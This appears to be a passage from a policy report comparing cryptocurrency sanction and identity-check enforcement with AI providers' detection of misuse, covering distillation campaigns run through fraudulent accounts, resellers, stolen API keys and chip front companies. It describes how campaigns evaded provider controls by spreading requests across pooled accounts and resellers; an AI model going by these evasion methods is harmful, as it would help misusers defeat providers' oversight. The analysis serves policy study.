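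Wu and Bear have some direct evidence of the change. The share of depositors whose funds came from a centralized exchange fell from about 14 percent before the sanctions to under 3 percent afterwards, while the share whose funds came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76 to 95 percent. This fits their conclusion, but it has another possible explanation. Once exchanges began blocking payments to Tornado Cash, lawful customers also had a reason to move coins through a private address first, and the data would then show their source of funds as unknown.

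They concede that the sanctions hampered criminals, who had to move to other mixers that governments then sanctioned or seized. By 2025, they write, the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers for services that convert coins or move them between blockchains. This is hard to reconcile with the 78 percent figure unless those criminals carried out only a few of the 60 thefts. Chainalysis estimated that a group it calls cybercriminal administrators lost an average of $750,000 each in revenue when the US sanctioned laundering services they used, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. The estimate depends on a guess at what they would otherwise have earned.

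The sanctions also affected innocent people. In the two days after the announcement, somebody sent tiny, unsolicited sums from Tornado Cash to well-known addresses. Liu and colleagues calculate that 12 ether was enough to taint addresses holding at least 9 million ether. Services that blocked any address linked to Tornado Cash, however slightly, then turned away some of the owners. An AI company that bans every account sharing a payment card or internet connection with a known misuser risks the same kind of mistake.

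### What returned when the sanctions ended

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a program nobody can alter is not property the Treasury can block. Deposits to Tornado Cash stayed low for the next four months. The Treasury removed it from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and in April deposits rose by 69 percent and the number of depositing addresses more than doubled, according to Bitquery. The timing is good evidence that the sanctions had been keeping people away, and that users were waiting for the Treasury to act even after the court ruled.

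Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end in June 2025, found no clear rebound in Tornado Cash activity and reported that the balances in its pools kept falling. Bitquery's figures for Ethereum contradict both findings. Deposits rose from 4,398 in the first quarter of 2025 to 9,520 in the second, and the balance had mostly been growing since late 2022. Bitquery is probably right about the balances, because Brownworth and colleagues had already found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before.

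By July 2026 Tornado Cash was receiving more deposits than ever, 11,419 in a month. But 65 percent of them went into the pool for the smallest deposits, which took in 0.6 percent of the ether. The number of depositing addresses was still about a third below its old peak. The 100 largest depositors supplied 42 percent of the ether after the delisting, compared with 24 percent before the sanctions. On one day in November 2025, 16 new addresses deposited about 107,000 ether, a third of that quarter's total, in what looks like a coordinated operation.

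Some of the missing users had gone elsewhere. Wu and Bear find that Railgun, a privacy protocol that screens deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, grew from 13 percent of Ethereum mixer transactions in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025. They treat this as a move to "compliant" privacy. But Railgun did not reject any coins from Tornado Cash until June 2024, and it returned only 22 percent of the roughly 2,321 ether from Tornado Cash that users deposited after that, according to Liu and colleagues.

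### Seized services and their replacements

Police can shut down a service that has an operator and servers within their reach. On the same day in April 2022, the US sanctioned Hydra, a Russian-language drug market, and Garantex, the Russian exchange that used Binance accounts. German police seized Hydra's servers, and its inflows dropped to zero, according to Fintech News Switzerland. Nobody seized Garantex, and its average monthly inflows rose from $620.8 million to about $1.3 billion.

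The date and the sanctions were the same in both cases, so the seizure is the most likely reason for the difference. But Hydra was a drug market, while the other was an exchange, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just given ordinary Russians new reasons to move money through cryptocurrency. Hydra's sellers also started selling on other markets. Chainalysis estimated that all darknet markets together took in about $1.5 billion in 2022, down from $3.1 billion in 2021, so much of the trade does not seem to have moved with them, at least in the first year.

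The record for mixers is less encouraging. The US sanctioned the mixer Blender in May 2022. Another, Sinbad, opened that autumn, and the Treasury later said some industry experts believed it was Blender's successor. In March 2023 German and American authorities seized ChipMixer and about 1,900 bitcoin. ChipMixer had processed over $3 billion since 2017. In November 2023 police seized Sinbad too. Chainalysis then reported that North Korean hackers had turned to another mixer, YoMix, whose inflows had grown more than fivefold in 2023.

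Chainalysis also estimated that illicit addresses sent about $504 million to mixers in 2023, half as much as in 2022. Hackers stole less than half as much in 2023 as the year before, so mixers would probably have received less even without the seizures.

Garantex lost its servers in March 2025. According to the Treasury, Garantex employees had created a replacement, Grinex, and moved customers' funds there. Inflows to three smaller exchanges that the US sanctioned in 2024 fell by an average of 82 percent within three months, according to the tracing company TRM Labs. Police had also seized the website of one of them, Cryptex, so the drop can't be attributed to sanctions alone. The figure also doesn't show where the customers went.

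### Exchanges with and without identity checks

Binance's decision to make identity checks compulsory in August 2021 would be an ideal test, but there doesn't seem to be a published study of how its illicit deposits changed. The next best evidence compares different exchanges over the same period. Liu and colleagues traced ether withdrawn from Tornado Cash during the sanctions to eight exchanges that check identities and eight that let customers register and swap coins without giving personal details.

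| Exchange | Checks identities? | Ether received | Share of the 16 exchanges' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixedFloat | No | 25,451 | 20.7% |
| eXch | No | 22,019 | 17.9% |
| ChangeNOW | No | 3,942 | 3.2% |
| Binance | Yes | 20,097 | 16.3% |
| OKX | Yes | 15,420 | 12.5% |
| Coinbase | Yes | 961 | 0.8% |
| Kraken | Yes | 409 | 0.3% |

FixedFloat, a small service, received more of this money than Binance did. Identity checks therefore seem to push suspicious money away, or at least toward exchanges without them. But the comparison controls only for the source of the money and the period. Coinbase and Kraken are American and directly subject to the sanctions, which may explain their low figures better than their identity checks do. OKX began requiring identification only in November 2022, so some of its total may have arrived before then. Liu and colleagues also found that Tornado Cash money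 made up about as large a share of deposits at OKX and Bybit as at exchanges with no checks.

Only about a tenth of the ether leaving Tornado Cash went to any of these 16 exchanges. At least 42 percent of that tenth went to exchanges without identity checks, so no more than 6 or 7 percent of the total went directly to an exchange with them. Roughly a third of the ether went to services that move coins to other blockchains, and 27 percent went to exchanges that run as programs and have no customer files. Some of this money probably reached an exchange with identity checks later, by a longer route. Chainalysis estimated that mainstream exchanges received a larger share of illicit money in general, just under half of all funds leaving illicit addresses in 2022.

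### Why seized money is a poor measure of success

Chainalysis estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. Companies and governments appear to have frozen far less. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) reports about $1.41 billion in frozen USDT and $108 million in frozen USDC, the two largest stablecoins, over several years. More than 94 percent of the freezes had no matching public US sanction, so the companies that issue the coins made most of them on their own initiative or at the request of police.

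Dividing the money seized by the illicit total does not give a reliable success rate for enforcement, partly because the illicit total keeps changing. It covers only addresses that somebody has identified and leaves out coins such as Monero, as Chainalysis (2024) acknowledges. The company first put the total for 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised it to $46.1 billion a year later after identifying more addresses. That revision alone would have cut a success rate for 2023 by almost half.

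Sanctions on a busy exchange can also inflate the total, because Chainalysis counts a wallet as illicit if it belongs to a sanctioned entity, according to Inquirer's *Crypto crime hits record $20B in 2022, report shows*. Sanctioned entities made up 44 percent of the record total for 2022, according to Axios' *Sanctions fuel boom in illicit crypto activity* (2023), and without them it would have been about $11 billion instead of $20 billion. Much of the sanctioned share came from the exchange Garantex, and Chainalysis thought most of that business was probably "Russian users using a Russian exchange", according to The Business Standard's *Crypto crime hits record $20bn in 2022*.

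The amount seized is just as hard to interpret. Agents recovered about four fifths of the bitcoin stolen from Bitfinex, but by then those coins were worth 50 times the value of the entire theft when it happened. In October 2025 US prosecutors asked a court to forfeit about $15 billion in bitcoin from the alleged head of a network of scam centers. That is about a tenth of the illicit total for 2025, although the coins dated from years earlier.

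Even with perfect data, the seizure rate would not measure deterrence. Suppose criminals move $100 million a year and police seize $2 million of it. If a new identity rule then leads half of them to give up, and police seize $1 million of the remaining $50 million, the illicit flow has halved but the seizure rate is still 2 percent. An AI company's published count of banned accounts has much the same problem, since a lower number could mean less misuse or worse detection.

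### The dispute over Pol's estimate

The best-known ratio of this kind covers money laundering in general. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that authorities recover around $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion in criminal money, or about 0.1 percent, and that businesses spend more than 100 times the amount recovered on complying with the rules. He concluded that the rules burden banks and ordinary citizens more than criminal enterprises.

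Two years earlier, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* that there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in most countries. If they are right, Pol's percentage is poorly supported. But his broader point would hold even if the true amount were a tenth of his figure, because authorities would still recover only 1 percent of it. In 2016, Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscate about 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

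Deterrence is a bigger problem for Pol's calculation, as is the use of bank and exchange records to solve crimes where little money is left to recover. The child abuse cases that began with payments to Welcome to Video would hardly affect it. By his figures, the rules would cover their cost if they stopped criminals from making about a tenth of their money, counting each dollar prevented as a dollar gained. Nobody has shown whether they prevent that much.

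## Misuse and false accounts observed by AI and cloud providers

AI and cloud companies have mostly caught misusers by how their accounts behaved. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It had linked the accounts by their payments, timing and repetitive requests. Providers usually ban the accounts they find and rarely name anyone. None appears to have published how many misusers its identity checks have stopped.

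### How Anthropic connected 24,000 accounts

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic doesn't let competitors do it with Claude without permission, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three laboratories that got access anyway and had over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

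| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; technical details of the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Technical details of the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical details of the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

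A single request could look innocent, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt stood out because Anthropic can read the requests it receives and saw variations of this one arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Most of the accounts were not heavily used either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is roughly 700 each. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, and the other two laboratories' accounts fewer than 600. A usage limit on each account might have caught Moonshot's accounts but missed most of the others.

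Shared payment methods link AI accounts roughly as the co-spend rule links bitcoin addresses, but a reseller can mislead an analyst much as a CoinJoin does. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed in among those of unrelated customers. An analyst who treated the whole network as one misuser would blame those customers too. Banning accounts one at a time didn't work because the network replaced each one.

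Anthropic does not mention identity documents in its account of how it traced the laboratories. It mentions verification only among its remedies, which included tighter checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups. It says these were the routes most often exploited to set up false accounts.

A document check on every account would at least have made false accounts more expensive. If verified AI accounts cost $300 each, as the cheapest verified exchange accounts did in 2021, 24,000 of them would cost $7.2 million, compared with about $12,000 for text-message codes. But Moonshot's hundreds of accounts would still have cost less than $300,000, which an AI laboratory can easily afford.

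Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's analysis the way they could repeat one based on a public ledger. Anthropic also competes with all three laboratories. It says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with support from other companies that had seen the same behavior. In its account, Anthropic doesn't name any individual researcher or mention any lawsuit or arrest.

### Later campaigns

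The next large campaign used about as many accounts as the first three combined. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The campaign shows that false accounts were still available by the tens of thousands, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's tighter verification failed, because that verification covered only some types of account.

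In September Anthropic made further accusations. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, reports that they concerned seven laboratories and included an Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges. It also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. The summary is a weak source for the numbers, and the 151 million may include the exchanges in the June letter.

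Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports another of the September accusations, Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own. Some of the prompts contained sensitive military and government data. If this is right, the customers were using Claude without knowing it, and even they could not have told an investigator which company answered their requests.

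Google has seen similar attempts on a smaller scale. The Hacker News reports that Google disrupted efforts involving more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models.

### The US advisory and China's reply

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activity.

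The agencies describe a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The laboratories also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Pooling accounts let the laboratories spread out their requests and stay within usage limits, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026).

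The advisory lists three immediate actions for AI companies, and a stricter identity check is not one of them:

- Watch for suspicious behavior, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
- Subtly change the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share information with other model developers, cloud companies and resellers, to detect campaigns spread across several of them.

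If a provider changes the answers it gives to customers it suspects of distillation, a customer it wrongly suspects may get worse answers and never find out, whereas someone who fails an identity check knows it and can appeal.

The advisory gives little of the evidence behind its conclusions, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

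China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory. Xinhua's account of the commerce ministry's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the part of the accusation that matters most for identity rules.

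The ministry had given a similar answer about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, several of which described training on American models' answers. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. These documents support the claim that distillation happens, but they don't show that anyone used a false account.

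Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting on intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Naming the laboratories has therefore had little visible effect so far, as with naming North Korea's hackers.

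### Resellers of model access

When someone buys access through a reseller, the provider's records contain the reseller's name or a false one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. They first checked 92 projects that used language models through an API, drawn from two 2024 research conferences, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched public code for those services' web addresses, repeated the process, and identified 17 services that researchers had used for 187 papers.

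Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid Chinese company registration, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. A provider that wanted to make resellers check their own customers would have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

The known customers were mostly academics, many of them in China, where some American models aren't officially available. Most had probably done nothing worse than break a provider's terms. Their requests still make it harder to identify anyone with worse intentions, just as people who joined Tornado Cash for its rewards made it harder to identify other users, although the reward seekers were easier to rule out.

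Some customers may not have received the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three of the services by comparing their answers with those of the official models. Eleven failed the comparison, and another three differed substantially. On one set of medical questions, a Gemini model scored about 84 percent through Google's service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The comparison can't prove which model answered, but someone who needs a strong model for misuse can't rely on a reseller to provide one.

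Resellers now offer newer models too. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, published in November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For identical requests, five of the services reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers bill) than the official API did. Either these services overstated the token count or they sent the model extra text.

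Free access attracts resellers as well. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects, 93 percent of them created in 2026, that repackage free use of AI services for other software. That percentage may overstate the growth, because older projects may have disappeared after a complaint. The projects drew on 64 services, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen, so Chinese companies have this problem too.

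Hou and colleagues could examine the terms of 62 services, and 58 of them explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. But terms of service are hard to enforce against an anonymous user, especially one with a free account, which gives the provider no payment card to trace.

### Stolen credentials

Companies usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that the software sends with each request. Anyone who gets the key can use the model, and the provider's records will show that use under the customer's name. The customer may notice only when the bill arrives. In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges on one victim's account.

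The best-documented case comes from a Microsoft lawsuit. In July 2024 the company noticed that someone was using paying customers' access keys to make images that its rules prohibited. That December it sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they had collected exposed keys, built software for using them, and resold access to others, some of whom made fake sexual images of celebrities.

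In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations.

An identity check at sign-up would not have helped, because the customers on record were real companies that had done nothing wrong. The lawsuit seems to have produced some of the leads. After the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, members began speculating online about who the ten unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. They had hidden successfully from Microsoft, but became less careful once they feared that another member would talk.

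A provider can detect stolen keys by watching for sudden changes in a customer's usage, as a bank does with stolen cards. The victim also has a reason to cooperate, unlike someone who has rented out their own identity.

### Front companies for chips

The largest allegation about a front company concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips or computing power to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company and that U.S. and Singaporean officials were investigating it. Nvidia said the same year that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that the chips had gone elsewhere.

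Nvidia's inspections address only part of the allegation against Megaspeed. An inspector can count the chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example, but can't see whether an engineer in Shanghai is using them. Checking that would require login records or the company's contracts with its customers. Nobody has publicly proved either that Megaspeed moved chips to China or that it served as a front for a Chinese user.

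Smaller front companies can be cruder. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China, partly through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, according to the indictment, never sold any real estate. Prosecutors say the group exported 400 chips before agents disrupted two later shipments. A seller might have stopped the purchase without checking anyone's identity, by asking why a real estate company needed AI chips.

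Until recently, a Chinese company often did not need a front company to rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a local telecommunications company, which US rules allowed. The November 2026 rule restricts such arrangements, so front companies could soon be more common than the record so far suggests.

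### Counting cases in the threat reports

AI companies regularly publish accounts of misuse they have found. The table counts the cases in five of them.

| Provider and date | Cases | People named | Companies named as responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
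| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI named only one company, a marketing firm in the Philippines that it connected to an influence operation. The three companies in the last row are the Chinese laboratories. Providers may know more names than they publish, since naming someone risks a lawsuit and could interfere with a police investigation.

Providers usually responded by banning the accounts. Anthropic said it had also told authorities about at least three of its 15 cases from 2025: a hacker who extorted money from organizations, North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs, and an espionage campaign. Providers seldom say what the authorities did next.

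They also rarely explain what first drew their attention, so a full count by method of detection isn't possible. When they do explain, they mostly cite the user's activity. In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed suspicious behavior in September 2025, spent ten days working out how far it extended, and banned accounts as it found them. By then, the hackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, had attacked about 30 organizations and broken into a few. A provider clearly stopped the misuser before any use of the model in only one of the 28 cases, in which North Korean hackers created accounts and Anthropic's automated systems banned them before any prompt was sent.

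Cases in Google's reports are harder to count because the reports group users by government. In January 2025, Google said state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and that Iranian groups used it most. Google has tracked many of these groups for years through their hacking operations, so it can recognize some of them without knowing any member's identity.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". Only one case, which involved distillation, used its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos-class models. That case may be Moonshot's, which the US advisory accuses of copying Claude Fable 5. The report might include so few cases with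 these models because access to them was tighter, because they were available for less of the period, or because some misuse went unnoticed.

Published misuse cases are a tiny and unusual selection. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chooses the most notable and novel. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025, far more than it writes about. None of these figures include undetected misusers, who probably include some of the most careful.

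### Careless users and court records

A chatbot provider can learn more about a careless user from its logs than an exchange can, because people tell chatbots about themselves, while a bitcoin payment includes no description of the activity behind it. In one of OpenAI's June 2025 cases, a member of an influence operation that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing the operation's work.

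In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. The suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some harmless prompts and the answers. OpenAI supplied data, but agents identified him from personal details he had revealed to the undercover agent, such as his connection to the US military.

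In other cases police already had a suspect when they found the chats. In October 2025 prosecutors charged a man with starting what became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, and cited his question to ChatGPT about who is to blame for a fire started by a cigarette. His phone's location and his emergency calls had already placed him near the fire. In Missouri, police investigating damage to 17 parked cars searched a student's phone with his consent and found that he had described the damage to ChatGPT and asked whether he would go to jail. The chats helped build both cases, but neither case depended on a provider's identity check.

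OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, according to Forbes, and handed over information from 132 accounts. In the year to September 2023, Coinbase received about 90 times as many requests per month. Police may not yet have been used to asking AI companies for data, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

Providers usually ban accounts without reporting them, but child abuse material is an exception. US law requires online services to report it to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. Wired reported that OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. These reports are the closest AI equivalent to the suspicious activity reports that exchanges file, and police can act on them more easily if the account has a real name attached.

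For other kinds of danger, the provider decides whether to tell anyone. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Employees considered contacting the police, but the company decided the threat was not imminent enough. The following February the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not discover the user's second account until after police released the user's name. It later loosened its rules for contacting police.

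An identity check that recognized returning customers might have exposed the second account earlier. It would not have changed the decision in June, when OpenAI already considered the first account dangerous enough to ban. In this case, a duty to report might have mattered more than an identity check.

### Results of AI identity checks so far

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many users it has asked for identification, how many failed or gave up, or how many of those who passed later misused Claude. OpenAI, which has had an identity check for organizations since April 2025, doesn't seem to have published such figures either.

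Commentary on the checks is mostly prediction. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to connect a user's activity across accounts. It also expects some users to switch to companies without checks or run models on their own computers. The analysis gives no data on whether either has happened.

Resellers still sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the checks haven't closed the market. They may still have reduced the number of resellers or raised prices. Regular surveys of gray-market prices for verified AI accounts would help measure the checks' effect, because rising prices would suggest that the checks were getting harder to defeat.

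Providers could also test identity checks directly. Suppose a provider selects 10,000 accounts that look somewhat risky and asks the owners of a random half for identification. Over the next six months, it bans 250 of the 5,000 unchecked accounts for serious misuse and 100 of the 5,000 checked ones. The difference suggests that the check prevented about 60 percent of the serious misuse the provider would otherwise have detected on those accounts. Some of the people deterred by the check would have gone elsewhere, and careful misusers might have escaped notice in both groups. The provider would also need to compare how many apparently honest customers left each group, since some people will stop using a chatbot rather than show a passport.

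## An estimate for AI, by type of misuser

With identity checks on model access, the authorities might identify and act against two or three of every 100 careless misusers, but fewer than one in 100 of those who buy or organize concealment. Nobody has measured the inputs to these estimates for AI, so the estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. The check itself accounts for less than one percentage point of either rate, because providers probably overlook a lot of misuse and the police pursue little of what providers find. For rented chips, by contrast, checks would help most with the largest customers, as long as the checks identify the company behind the one that signs the contract.

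### What AI investigators lack

Cryptocurrency investigators can apply each new discovery to old payments because the ledger is permanent. An AI provider that builds a better detector can run it only on the logs it still has, and no one else can run it. Police also can't obtain logs that the provider has already deleted. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) points out that how long logs are kept depends on the provider and on how the customer reached the model.

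A thief eventually has to cash out stolen bitcoin, while a model's answer is useful immediately. This difference matters less for fraud, since someone who has a chatbot write scam messages still has to collect the victims' money. A bank or an exchange may then have the fraudster's name even if the AI provider doesn't. The AI provider's own identity check adds the most where no money changes hands, as with harassment, sabotage or espionage.

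After the theft from Binance in October 2026, companies and authorities froze, seized or returned nearly half of the money. An AI provider can't take back an answer, but it can stop a customer from using rented chips. Egan and Heim note that a cloud company can do this at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a provider that stops one early prevents most of the work, though the customer may have saved a copy of the partly trained model.

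### What AI providers can see

A model provider's main advantage over an exchange is that it can read what customers ask for. How much this helps depends on how the misuser spreads the work. One threat to monitoring that Ansari lists is a user who divides requests among many false accounts so that no single account looks unusual. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused did much the same, and Anthropic found them by comparing accounts, which it could do because all the requests came to one company. If the laboratories had divided the requests evenly among five companies, each company would have seen only a fifth of them.

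Compute providers can't read their customers' work, but they usually know about large jobs in advance because customers must arrange them with a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below or well above a threshold set at the level of the leading models, with few near it. If so, the exact threshold matters less than it does for bank deposits, which can be any amount.

Electricity use is a weaker clue to AI training than people sometimes suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, no more than a large office building might use. Egan and Heim treat 10 megawatts, about 67 times as much, as enough for a large training run, and they cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size. Governments could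 keep track of that many buildings, but they couldn't tell AI training from a climate simulation by reading a power meter.

Software can recognize AI training more accurately by combining power use with network traffic and how hard the chips are working. Ansari reports that such software has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. It does worse when a customer splits the training among several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Recognizing training is also only a small part of recognizing misuse, since nearly everyone who trains a large model does so lawfully.

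### Open models, other providers and owned chips

Someone who doesn't want to show a passport can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. The strongest closed models are better, but extra computing can make up some of the difference. A user can ask a weaker model the same question many times and have it compare and combine its answers. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a small Qwen model that performed as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when used this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These were ordinary benchmarks, so the results don't show how much extra computing helps with misuse such as a cyberattack.

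Someone who avoids one identity check this way may face another. A small open model runs on a good laptop, but a large one needs several data-center chips, which most people would have to rent. The rental company then has a billing record, although it can't see what the customer asks the model. US rules don't currently require the company to check a customer's identity for such a small order.

Misusers can also go to a provider that the rules don't cover, or one whose identity isn't public. On August 20, 2026, a free reasoning model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The listing did not name its developer, according to *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*. An investigator could ask OpenRouter for its records, but would not know which other company had received the requests.

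The main alternative to renting large amounts of computing is owning the chips. Buyers avoid every check on renters, so stopping misuse depends on how well sellers check buyers and whether anyone inspects the chips after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved shipping real servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

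Few individuals could organize that, so owning hardware is mostly a way for companies and states to avoid know-your-customer checks. Anyone whose purpose doesn't require the best model available can avoid them by using an open model.

### Four steps to identifying a misuser

An identity rule leads to someone's identification only if four things happen. The misuser has to use a provider that the rule covers (q), and somebody has to notice the misuse (d). The provider's records must then lead to the true person (v), and someone has to act on the name (r), for example with an arrest, a charge, a sanction or a lawsuit. Each letter stands for the probability of that step once the earlier ones have happened, so the overall chance is their product:

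chance of identification = q × d × v × r

Suppose 90 percent of careless misusers use a covered provider, and the provider notices half of those. Its records lead to the right person 90 percent of the time (v = 0.9), and someone acts on 70 percent of the names. The chance that a careless misuser is identified and acted against is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 28 percent. Know-your-customer rules mainly raise v. If v were only 0.6 without them, the chance would be 19 percent. For a sophisticated misuser, values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 for the same four steps give a chance of 0.75 percent.

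These numbers are only illustrative. Judging by Welcome to Video, an r of 0.7 is much too high for ordinary misuse. Police had seized that site's server, so nobody had to notice the members individually, and the first two steps were certain. The arrests announced by October 2019 equaled about 8 percent of the paying members, so v × r was about 0.08. That means police acted on about 17 percent of the names if they could have named half the members, or about 8 percent if they could have named nearly all of them. Later arrests would raise these figures somewhat, but police treated that crime as urgent and would probably pursue a smaller share of people who use a chatbot to write phishing emails.

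### Estimates for model access

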